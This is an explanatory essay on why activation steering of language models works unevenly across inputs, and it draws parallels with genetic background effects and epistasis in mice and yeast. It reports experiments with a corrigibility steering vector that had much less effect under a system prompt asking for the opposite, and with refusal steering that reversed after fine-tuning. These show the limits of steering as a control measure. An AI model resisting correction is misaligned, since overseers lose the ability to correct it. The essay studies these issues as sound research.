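# Context dependence of activation steering and what genetics says about it

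## Steering a network and knocking out a gene

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state or subtracts the list from it. Researchers use the technique to study how models work, and some hope to use it for control, for instance to make a model flatter its users less. It works on average for many behaviours, but on a single input it may do very little, and sometimes it does the reverse of what the researcher wanted.

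Geneticists disable a gene to find out what it does, and the answer can depend on which animal they disabled it in. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) mentions a mutation that supported opposite conclusions about the same gene in different strains of laboratory mice. Geneticists have long asked when an effect measured in one setting will hold in another, and people who steer networks now face the same question.

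### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer are its activations, and they change with the input. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, determine what each layer computes. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

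A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result, so that a running sum travels up the stack:

h(next layer) = h + (what the layer computes from h and from the vectors of earlier tokens)

This running sum is the residual stream, and later layers get their information from it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced features that early layers wrote into a small subspace of the stream, a handful of its many directions, and that later layers read out. An intervention in the middle of a network can reach the output because it changes this sum. Whatever a researcher adds at layer 13 is still there at layer 32 unless a layer in between adds its opposite, and all the layers in between work from the altered sum.

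### Making and applying a steering vector

The most common method comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). It uses pairs of prompts that differ in only one place. In an example from Braun, the prompt offers two lettered options, 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy ends with the letter of the short-sighted answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher runs the model on both copies, records the residual stream at one chosen layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracts the second recording from the first. Because the question is identical in both copies, most of the information about dollars and weeks cancels. The remainder should represent the difference between a short-sighted choice and a patient one.

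It will also contain whatever separates an A from a B. The letters leave their own trace in the activations, and a single pair cannot tell the two apart. The remedy is to average over many pairs (Braun used 250 for each vector) and to shuffle which letter stands for which answer, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, do. In symbols, with N questions x, each with an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that shows its opposite:

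v = (1/N) Σ [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

The vector v is the steering vector. To apply it, the researcher runs the model on a new prompt and, at the chosen layer, changes the residual stream from h to

h + αv

where α is the strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They asked Llama 2 7B about a plan to eat only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13 at strength 2, the model called it a great idea. At strength −2 it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar and fat. The useful range of α is limited, because larger multipliers made the text itself worse, in the judgement of human readers as well as of the model that graded it.

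The method has barely changed in three years. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracts the average activation on one class of items from the average on another, scales the difference to length one and adds α times the result at layer 40, halfway through the network. A run with α at zero serves as the control. The main choices left to the researcher are which texts to use and at which token to record activations, so two groups that each build a sycophancy vector may well end up with different ones. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varies only these choices, keeping the later intervention fixed, to see how they affect the steering.

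Because αv contains no term for the input, steering adds the same vector whether the prompt concerns dessert or tax law, but the activation h it is added to varies with the prompt.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Making a steering vector from prompt pairs requires choosing a behaviour in advance. Another approach is to start with the activations and look for their components. The usual working assumption is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, called a feature. Networks appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which makes features hard to find by looking at one neuron at a time.

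A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of features drawn from a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is on the current token. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps nearly all the f's at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is a lot for so few features but leaves up to 35% unexplained.

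One of the features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version with this feature turned up, called *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours. If asked how to spend 10 dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and using the money to pay the toll.

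Clamping a feature, which means holding it at the same value on every input, differs slightly from adding a vector. Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while the shift from clamping depends on how active the feature already was.

### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a network to show what happens without it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for taking networks apart, gives "knockout" as another name for it and describes two common versions, which set the part's activations either to zero or to their average over many texts. Zero is cruder because the part may never take that value in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value and not from the loss of the part.

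Templeton and colleagues ablated features by clamping them to zero while the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Removing a feature for California was among the five ablations that most weakened the correct answer, "Sacramento", relative to "Albany". They then changed the sentence to one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the correct answer is "Boston". Removing the California feature now made little difference, although the features for Bryant and the Los Angeles Lakers still mattered. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the result is unsurprising, since naming the Boston Celtics doesn't require thinking of California. But someone who tested only the second sentence would have concluded that the California feature has almost no effect.

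### Genes, strains and knockouts

A gene is an inherited stretch of DNA that influences how an organism develops and works, in most familiar cases by specifying a protein. The same gene can exist in different versions, called alleles. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" early in the twentieth century. He also introduced "genotype" for the genes an organism carries and "phenotype" for its measurable traits, such as height, growth rate and behavior.

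Johannsen also argued for using inbred lines, which Tautz and colleagues consider the most important part of what he set out. In an ordinary population, any two animals differ in many genes. If one is heavier than the other, the cause could be any of those genes, or the food. Repeated mating between close relatives produces a strain whose members are genetically almost identical, so differences between them come from the environment, chance events in development or measurement errors. If a geneticist changes one gene in some members of the strain, and they differ consistently from unchanged members kept in the same conditions, the gene is very probably the reason. Gregor Mendel had already selected uniform lines of peas before making his crosses.

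In a knockout, a geneticist disables a gene completely and compares the result with unaltered members of the strain. In yeast, this can mean deleting a gene and measuring how fast the cells grow without it. When systematic knockouts became possible, geneticists were surprised early on by how many had no obvious phenotype, at least in the laboratory.

An experiment on a uniform strain takes place in only one genome. Everything the geneticist held constant to get a clean result may have contributed to that result. Tautz and colleagues even call the exactness of work with inbred strains an illusion that depends on the precise conditions of the experiment. Goldstein and Ehrenreich (2020), in *The complex role of genetic background*, use the term "background effect" for when a mutation's effect varies with the rest of the genome. For example, losing a gene may change a trait a lot in one individual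 and not at all in another.

### The question the two fields share

Suppose an intervention has an effect in one setting. Is that effect a property of the part, or of the part in its setting?

Taken strictly, the question answers itself. No gene does anything outside a cell, and no feature does anything outside a network. The version worth asking is one of degree. Let y be the quantity somebody measures and b the background, meaning everything that the intervention leaves alone. The effect in that background is

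Δ(b) = y(with the intervention, in b) − y(without it, in b)

If Δ is about the same for every b that is likely to occur, it is safe to speak of what the gene or the vector does, and one good measurement is enough for all of them. If Δ varies widely, that measurement is weak evidence about the next case. If Δ changes sign from one background to the next, the measurement gives the wrong direction for the effect. An average over many backgrounds does not show which of these situations holds, since a moderate average can come from uniform moderate effects or from large effects that partly cancel.

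To set evidence from networks beside evidence from organisms, one needs to say what matches what:

| In a network | In an organism |
|---|---|
| a feature, or the direction of a steering vector | a gene |
| ablation or steering | a knockout |
| a measured behaviour, such as the probability of an answer | a phenotype |
| the input, the rest of the network's state and its weights | the strain, meaning the rest of the genome |

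The comparison in the second row is loose. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) borrows the geneticists' word "knockout" for replacing chosen activations with zero or a reference mean while leaving the network's other operations unchanged. But this knockout lasts for only one run of the model, whereas a mouse that lacks a gene from conception lacks it in every cell throughout development. Ablating the weights is closer to a gene knockout because, according to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), changing the parameters alters all the computations they generate, while changing activations alters only one. Steering with a positive strength is still less like a gene knockout than replacing activations is, and more like increasing a gene's activity.

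The first row also has problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to cells, but caution that features are not yet as well defined as cells. There is serious doubt about whether a feature is enough like a gene to support the comparison, and no one can judge that without the evidence from both fields.

### What counts as background in a network

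The last row of the table combines a network's three kinds of background, which are better kept separate: the input, the other interventions active at the same time, and the model's own weights.

The input changes most often. Panickssery and colleagues tested a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, on Llama 2 13B Chat under different system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question). With no system prompt, adding the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The probability rose from 0.79 to 0.93 under a prompt that asked for corrigible behaviour, and from 0.53 to 0.59 under a prompt that asked for the opposite. Because a probability cannot go above 1, a high starting point could explain the smaller rise under the corrigible prompt. It cannot explain the rise under the opposite prompt,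 which started lower than the run with no prompt and was less than a quarter as large. These are averages over 50 questions, and the effect varies more between single inputs. Tan and colleagues found behaviours for which almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour.

The effect of steering can even depend on where in the input it is applied. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted one for "green", steering at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they steered at the line break before the second line, where the model's features for candidate rhymes were active.

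Researchers often make several changes at once, so each intervention becomes part of the background for the others. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it normally completes with "Austin". They suppressed the model's Texas features, activated features for California, and got "Sacramento". The California features acted in a network that had already lost the competing answer, and the combined result does not show what either change would have done alone.

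The weights are the nearest thing a network has to a strain, since they persist from one input to the next and differ from model to model, but further training changes them. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, continuing its training on a small set of examples, and then steered it. Adding the refusal vector to the fine-tuned model lowered its refusal score, which they describe as counter-intuitive. The effects of steering can also differ sharply between separate models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered a Llama model and a Qwen model towards a task and compared the intended vector with other directions of equal length. In Llama the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and none of four other directions got above 0.09. In Qwen the intended vector reached 0.54, and three directions included only for comparison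 had larger effects.

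## How the same change can have different effects

An intervention has different effects in different backgrounds whenever the output is a nonlinear function of what the intervention changes. Networks and cells are both nonlinear in many places, so some context dependence is normal and needs no special mechanism. Calculus also shows that a steering vector's effect depends on the input for the same reason that it depends on a second steering vector.

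### Slope and curvature

Let h be the residual stream at the layer where a researcher steers, and let f be the output that the researcher measures. For a yes-or-no question, f could be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". (A logit is the raw score a model computes for each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.) Adding αv changes f by

f(h + αv) − f(h) = α ∇f(h)·v + ½ α² vᵀHv + …

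The gradient ∇f(h) lists how steeply f rises with each number in h, so ∇f(h)·v is the slope of f in the direction of the steering vector. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of f, which show how the slopes change as h changes. The dots stand for terms in α³ and higher powers.

Moving α steps along v changes f by the same amount from every h exactly when the slope ∇f(h)·v is the same at every h. The slope has to be the same because only the first term counts at very small strengths. An equal slope everywhere is also enough, because the change in f is then always α times that slope. The function can still curve in ways that leave this slope unchanged.

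Suppose now that the state differs by δ. The slope along v becomes

∇f(h + δ)·v ≈ ∇f(h)·v + δᵀHv

and the effect of steering changes by about α δᵀHv. Two prompts can differ in a thousand ways and still respond alike, provided δᵀHv is close to zero. Nothing in the formula depends on where δ came from. It may be the difference between two prompts, or it may be a second steering vector βw at the same layer, in which case the effect of the first vector changes by about αβ wᵀHv. Since H is symmetric, each vector alters the other's effect by the same amount.

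These approximations are good only for small changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the first-order effect of adding a vector to a feed-forward layer, with an error that grows as the square of the vector's length. Steering vectors are often not small, and the difference between two prompts is rarely small. For a change of any size, the effect equals α times the average slope along the straight path from h to h + αv.

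Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated a Hessian of this kind for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviours and three layers in each. Their f was the negative log probability of a token that opens the wanted reply, averaged over 12 prompts. Across the 36 combinations, the curvature in the most curved direction was 50 to 3,727 times that in the least curved one. They then steered with only the part of the usual vector that lay in the 15 most curved directions, which favoured the wrong response on 53 to 100% of inputs. Azizi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of anti-steering. The highest rates, such as 100% at every layer for refusal in Llama, are good evidence for it, but the lower ones are weak evidence because random directions also favoured the wrong response on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions.

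### Epistasis, and two things it can mean

To measure an interaction between two changes A and B, a geneticist makes each one alone and then makes both together. Call the resulting changes in the trait d_A, d_B and d_AB. The pairwise epistasis is

E_AB = d_AB − d_A − d_B

and it is zero when the separate effects simply add up. The statistician R. A. Fisher used the word "epistacy" for any statistical departure from additivity, according to Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* writes the same quantity with the trait values of the four genotypes, w₀₀ + w₁₁ − w₀₁ − w₁₀. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, use the formula unchanged for ablations in neural networks.

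Regrouping the terms gives

E_AB = (d_AB − d_B) − d_A

The bracket is the effect of A in a background that already contains B. Epistasis is therefore a background effect in which we know which difference in the background is responsible. Strain comparisons leave that difference unidentified, and Goldstein and Ehrenreich describe a background effect as epistasis between a mutation and unknown loci, places in the genome where the individuals differ. For two steering vectors, E_AB equals αβ wᵀHv from above, up to higher-order terms.

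Geneticists have made the same expansion. *Epistasis from functional dependence of fitness on underlying traits* (Chiu, Marx and Segrè, 2012) treats fitness as a function F of two simpler traits, such as how fast a bacterium respires and ferments. It assumes that the mutations do not interact in their effects on either trait, and expands F to second order. The expansion still contains epistasis in fitness, in terms that depend on the shape of F. Even two mutations that affect separate traits will usually interact in their effect on fitness, unless F is a function of the first trait multiplied by a function of the second.

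The same value of E_AB can describe a change of size or a change of sign. If A adds 3 to the output on its own and 1 when B is present, E_AB is −2. It is also −2 if A adds 1 on its own and subtracts 1 when B is present. *Ensemble epistasis* gives the usual names: magnitude epistasis when only the size of a mutation's effect changes, sign epistasis when the effect is positive in one background and negative in another, and reciprocal sign epistasis when this is true of both mutations. The difference matters greatly for controlling a model, because a change of size makes the intervention too weak or too strong, while a sign reversal makes it do harm, and turning up the strength may make the harm worse. Reversals occur in real networks. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing one row of weights from the small language model SmolLM2 is nearly harmless on its own, but repairs the model after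 a certain other row has been deleted.

A function with two thresholds is enough to produce all of this:

f(p) = max(0, p) − 3·max(0, p − 2)

Here p could be how far the state already points in some direction. One unit responds once p passes 0 and pushes the output up. Another responds once p passes 2 and pushes the output down three times as strongly. The intervention adds 1 to p.

| Starting p | f before | f after | Effect |
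|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The intervention is the same in every row, and there is no noise. If p starts at 1 and A and B each add 1, either alone raises the output from 1 to 2, but together they raise p to 3 and lower the output to 0. The interaction is therefore E_AB = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. B might be a second steering vector or a prompt that raises p by 1.

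The toy example also shows a weakness of the expansion. This f consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the two corners. A researcher who measured the curvature at p = 1.9 would find none and have no warning that the slope changes from +1 to −2 at p = 2.

### Where a transformer bends

Since the residual stream is a sum, the nonlinearity comes from what each layer does with that sum. The layer normalises the stream, moves information between tokens through attention, normalises again, and passes each token through a feed-forward network.

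In its simplest form, a unit of a feed-forward layer computes max(0, w·h + c), where w and c are weights. Steering adds αw·v to the sum inside. This addition is the same for every prompt (normalisation aside), but it has no effect if the prompt has left the unit far below its threshold. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) derives a smooth version of this for sparse autoencoder features, approximating the probability σ that a feature fires with an S-shaped curve. To first order, the change in that probability is proportional to σ(1 − σ). This factor is 0.25 for a feature that fires half the time and about 0.01 for one that fires 1% of the time, so the same push changes the second feature's probability about 25 times less. The second-order term has a further factor of (1 − 2σ), which is positive when σ is below one half and negative when it is above. As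 the steering strength rises, each further increase therefore has more effect on features that are mostly off and less on features that are mostly on.

Many recent models use gated units, which compute two readings of the state, g and u, and multiply a function of the first by the second: φ(g)·u. If steering shifts the readings by Δg and Δu, the first-order change that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives is, for one unit,

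φ′(g)·u·Δg + φ(g)·Δu

The shift in the gate, Δg, is multiplied by u, which the prompt determines. When u is negative, the first term has the opposite sign to Δg. A gated layer can therefore reverse an effect without a threshold.

Because of normalisation, the effect of a steering vector depends on the length of the state it is added to. The common form, RMSNorm, divides the state by its root-mean-square size, keeping only its direction, and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed learned weight. A steering vector of length 10 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 50 by 11 degrees, but a state of length 200 by only 3. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, which is one reason why a strength that works at one layer can fail at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures strength as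 a fraction of the current activation's length, because it compares three models and a single fixed α would be negligible in some places and overwhelming in others. This corrects for length but not for direction, because any part of v that lies along h only makes the state longer, and normalisation removes that change.

Sometimes a single coordinate accounts for most of the vector's length. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows that such a coordinate increases the divisor used in normalisation, which shrinks all the others. In the video models it examines, erasing these large coordinates at selected tokens strengthened what the layers wrote into the stream, and amplifying them suppressed it. The arithmetic is the same in a language model, where there is also direct evidence that normalisation weakens steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports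 that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers. When the insertion point was moved forward one component at a time, performance largely recovered once the vector was added after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25.

At extreme strengths, normalisation has the opposite effect and makes context irrelevant. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as α grows, the logits approach values that depend only on v, because the original state becomes negligible next to αv. Steering is then uniform across prompts, but the model no longer responds to them. At a strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

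The effect of a steering vector also depends on the other tokens, through attention. Each token computes a query, each earlier token j has a key k_j, and the product of the two is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, which set how much information the token takes from each of the others. If a researcher adds v with strength α at every position, the product of the new query and key has four terms, ignoring normalisation and the coding of word order. One is the old score. Two are the same for every j, so they have no effect, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The fourth is α q_v·k_j, where q_v is the query that the layer computes from v. This term varies with the key, so the vector redirects attention according to what the other words are. The size of the shift also depends on the starting shares. A small rise in a token's score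 changes its share about 25 times as much when that share is 50% as when it is 99%, for the same reason as with the features above.

All of these bends lie between the steered state and the output, but a concept's representation can itself be curved. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted an image generator for ordered series such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They found that the activations for the middle stages lie off the straight line between the two ends, so a fixed vector from "straight" to "coily" misses them. They replace the fixed vector with a displacement that depends on where the current state is along the curve and reduces to the ordinary αv if the curve is straight. The problem here is the choice of v, and it would remain even if the output were a linear function of the state.

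### The scale of measurement

Adding 2 to a logit difference raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88 and a probability of 0.95 to only 0.993. The first effect is almost nine times the second when measured in probability, but the two are equal in logits. Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on which scale the researcher uses.

The corrigibility vector of Panickssery and colleagues shows what this can and cannot explain. In probability, its effect with no system prompt was almost twice its effect under the prompt that asked for corrigible behaviour, and the effect under the opposing prompt was smaller still. In logits the three rises are 1.30, 1.26 and 0.24. The difference between the first two all but disappears. The third remains far smaller, so something in the network must respond differently under the opposing prompt. (These are logits of averages, which are not quite the averages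 of the logits.)

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, go further and propose that steering and prompting simply add up in logits. They put up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and steered it towards the persona at the same time. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer in character is

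a·m + b + γN^(1−κ)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants that they fit to the data. There is no term in which m and N multiply each other, and yet its predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. In probabilities the same formula implies a strong interaction: a small increase in strength can tip the model into the persona when the examples have brought it close to even odds, and does little when they have not. The formula describes averages over many questions, however, and it fails at large strengths.

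Azizi and colleagues separate two sources of curvature in their Hessian. The first is the step from logits to probabilities, which would add curvature even if every logit responded linearly. The second is nonlinearity in the layers. They consider the first part usually larger. But it is also large wherever the slope is steep, so high measured curvature alone is not evidence that the layers respond differently to different inputs.

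In genetics, the corresponding choice is between adding effects and multiplying them. Chiu and colleagues study a model in which a microbe's fitness is a benefit minus a cost. Suppose the benefit is 2, the cost is 1, and each of two mutations raises the benefit by a fifth. Fitness is 1 without mutations, 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 with either one, and 2.88 − 1 = 1.88 with both. If effects add, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 1.8, which is below 1.88, so the epistasis is positive. If they multiply, the expected fitness is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, which is above 1.88, so the epistasis is negative. The sign of E_AB therefore depends on the scale, although both mutations are beneficial on both scales.

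The multiplicative measure divides the fitness of the double mutant by the product of the fitnesses of the two single mutants, and taking logarithms turns it back into the additive formula. Many geneticists instead use a mixture of the two measures, subtracting the product from the observed fitness. Chitra and colleagues prove that this mixture always gives the correct sign for pairs of mutations, but it may give the wrong sign for three. When they recalculated 7,957 published interactions among triplets of yeast genes, 12% changed sign.

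The product rule fits yeast growth better than the additive rule. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) tested both rules on measurements from a collection of over 20 million single and double mutants. Where the fitter of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the product rule missed the double mutant's fitness by a median of 0.8%, and the additive rule by 9.8%. Individual pairs scattered widely around those medians. Under the product rule, a deletion that lowers a healthy strain's fitness by 0.28 lowers the fitness of a strain already at 0.72 by only about 0.20, and geneticists who use the rule do not count this difference as an interaction.

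Some reported interactions depend on the scale used to measure the trait. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, tested whether genetic scores, which sum the effects of many variants, have different effects in men and women. In about 300,000 British volunteers, the effect of the score for height differed between the sexes (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but the difference was no longer significant on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.09). A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men because men are taller on average. Across 32 traits, taking logarithms removed 23% of the significant interactions with sex, and allowing other powers of the trait removed 46%. Most interactions for testosterone, whose biology differs between the sexes, remained significant on every scale they tried.

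A sign reversal remains on any new scale that is an increasing function of the old one. For example, if an intervention raises y in one background and lowers it in another, it also raises log y in the first and lowers it in the second. Such a change of scale can alter the size of a difference but not its direction. E_AB compares the sizes of differences, so a non-zero E_AB can become zero on a new scale. A sign reversal is therefore much stronger evidence of context dependence than a non-zero E_AB.

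In a language model, a token's probability depends on its competitors' logits as well as its own. Suppose three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of steering strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to them, respectively. The second token's probability is 0.12 without steering and 0.33 at a strength of 2. At a strength of 4 it falls back to 0.12, even though the token's own logit has kept rising, because the third token's logit has risen faster and is now higher. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified model that most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall as steering strength increases, and they observed the same pattern in the transformers they tested. The peak comes at different strengths for different prompts, so the same strength can raise a token's probability after one prompt and lower it after another, even when every logit changes linearly.

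*Estimating directional epistasis* argues against trying out scales until an interaction disappears, because scales have meanings. Fitness, for instance, is essentially multiplicative. Logits are the better scale for testing whether two interventions work through separate routes in a network, but someone who wants to prevent a harmful answer has to consider its probability. Subtracting 2 from that answer's logit lowers its probability to 0.12 if it started at 0.50, but only to 0.72 if it started at 0.95.

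## The same knockout in different strains

The same change can have different effects when responses are curved or have thresholds, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Geneticists have counted background effects in mice, flies, worms and especially yeast, with estimates ranging from about 5% to 89%. The estimates vary mostly because the studies counted different things.

### One mutation in thirty strains of mice

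The opposite conclusions that Tautz and colleagues mention come from an experiment that Laura Sittig, Abraham Palmer and colleagues published in 2016 as *Genetic Background Limits Generalizability of Genotype-Phenotype Relationships*. They used null alleles, versions of a gene that have lost their function entirely, of two genes, Cacna1c and Tcf7l2. Human studies link Cacna1c to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and Tcf7l2 mainly to type 2 diabetes.

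*Palmer4*, the public data set for the Cacna1c mice (Sittig and Palmer, 2017), describes the cross. Males of the standard laboratory strain C57BL/6J, each with one null and one normal copy of the gene, mated with normal females from 30 inbred strains. On average, half of each litter inherits the null allele, so the mutants had normal siblings for comparison. The mice then went through tests of anxiety, exploration, swimming and startle.

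According to BioWorld, losing one copy of a gene often had a much stronger effect in some strains than in others, and in four instances it had opposite effects. Mice with a single copy of Tcf7l2, for example, startled less at a loud noise in some strains and more in others. Two laboratories that each kept only one strain could therefore have reported opposite effects of losing the gene, both from sound data. The strain also mattered much more than the animal's sex. All the strains came from one supplier and lived together, so Sittig considers large differences in their gut microbes unlikely.

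The design probably hides some background effects. Every mouse had a C57BL/6J parent, so all the mice shared half of their genome, and a variant that acts only when an animal has two copies would rarely have an effect. The null allele also always replaces the C57BL/6J copy of Cacna1c, so each mutant's only working copy comes from its mother's strain. If some strains carry a stronger version of the gene than others, the mutants will differ even without any contribution from other genes.

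A later experiment followed the same plan with Chd8, a gene linked to autism. Manal Tabbaa, Pat Levitt and colleagues mated females that lacked one copy of the gene with males of 33 strains, as The Transmitter's *CHD8 mutation in 33 mouse strains yields range of traits* reports. They tested eight mutants and eight normal mice of each sex per strain, more than 1,000 animals in all. Averaged over all the strains, the mutants differed from normal mice on almost every measure. For instance, they had larger brains and tended to win when two mice met in a narrow tube. But mutants with fathers from three of the strains differed significantly on seven traits, while those with fathers from two other strains differed on only two or three.

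Counts of significant traits exaggerate contrasts like this one because, with eight animals in a group, an effect of the same true size will reach significance in some strains and not in others by chance. Some of the difference may also come from the strains' baselines. Levitt points out that B6 mice, the usual choice for such work, are among the least social, which leaves little room for a mutation to make them less so. Even so, Levitt and Mark Zylka, a cell biologist who was not involved in the work, think strain differences could explain why laboratories have disagreed about Chd8. The group's later paper, *Offspring genetic diversity regulates rearing experiences that predict differential susceptibility*, likens variation across strains to variation among patients.

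Percival, Marangoni and colleagues (2017) measured how much a knockout's effect depends on the strain in *The Interaction of Genetic Background and Mutational Effects*. They bred knockouts of three related genes, Spry1, Spry2 and Spry4, into three inbred strains and located 54 landmarks on scans of each adult skull. Strain accounted for 23% of the variation in skull shape, Sprouty genotype for 11%, and their interaction for 12%. This comparison slightly favors the interaction, because it has 16 free parameters in the statistical model and the genotype has 8. Per parameter, the genotype explains about twice as much variation.

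They also found that loss of Spry1 made the skull smaller in C57BL/6J but larger in the FVB strain. This reversal is less certain than the general finding because each result is based on ten knockout skulls, and the test allowed for chance variation in the normal siblings' mean but not in the knockouts' mean.

### Genes that only some strains need

Surveying whole genomes in mice is too slow and expensive. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and it can live as haploid cells, which have one copy of each gene, so a single deletion removes the gene completely. The simplest measurement is whether the cell survives, and a gene is essential if the cell dies without it.

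Goldstein and Ehrenreich describe the first large screen of this kind, in which Dowell and colleagues deleted 5,100 genes, one at a time, from each of two strains. They found 894 genes essential in both strains and 57 essential in only one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Intraspecies Evolution of Fitness Effects of Yeast Genes*, add that 44 of the 57 were essential in one strain and 13 in the other, although the two strains' DNA is about 99.7% the same. The 57 genes are 6% of those essential in at least one strain and about 1% of those deleted.

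A more recent search with many more strains gives a similar figure. *The modifiers that cause changes in gene essentiality* (2026) identifies 39 genes that the laboratory strain needs but at least one of 18 natural strains can do without. The search covered about 800 genes (van Schie and van Leeuwen, *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast*, 2026), so the 39 are about 5% of them.

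Deleting an essential gene kills the cells before anyone can study them, so the protocol removes the gene from the chromosomes of a laboratory strain but leaves a copy on a plasmid, a small separate piece of DNA. The researcher crosses these cells with a natural isolate and obtains a colony of about 60,000 offspring, each with its own mixture of the parents' genes. A chemical then kills every cell that still has the plasmid. If the colony grows, some of the offspring can live without the gene. A control cross within the laboratory strain shows whether variants from the natural parent are the reason.

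In most cases the cause was a variant in a single modifier gene, and different strains tended to have different modifiers. However, simple causes are easier to detect with this method. About half the offspring inherit a variant that is enough to keep cells alive on its own, but when survival requires five unlinked variants, only about 1 in 32 inherits them all, and the resulting growth is easier to miss.

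*Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* covers the whole genome in 16 strains. Transposons are stretches of DNA that insert themselves into genes and disrupt them. If a gene never carries an insertion in living cells, it is probably essential. By this test, 567 genes, a little under a tenth of all yeast genes, were essential in some strains but not in others. Any two strains differed in between 62 and 258 genes, so the 57 that Dowell and colleagues found is unusually low. Yet only 3.5% of the genes essential in S288C, the standard laboratory strain, were dispensable in another strain. So most of the 567 must be genes that S288C can do without but some other strain needs. The search with 18 isolates could not have found these, because it started from the genes essential in S288C. Some of the 567 may also be mistakes,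 since van Schie and van Leeuwen consider tests of one gene at a time more accurate than pooled experiments like this one.

*Natural variants suppress mutations in hundreds of essential genes* (2021) reports a much higher figure. With only ten natural backgrounds, 149 of the 580 essential genes tested (26%) had defects that variants from at least one background could suppress. But the experiment used temperature-sensitive alleles, which fail when the cells are warm, instead of deletions, and a failed allele may still have a little function. The transposon study suggests that this residual function was enough for some backgrounds to survive. If so, the effect of partly losing a gene depends on the background much more often than the effect of losing it completely. This is relevant to steering, which seldom removes anything completely.

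### Growth instead of survival

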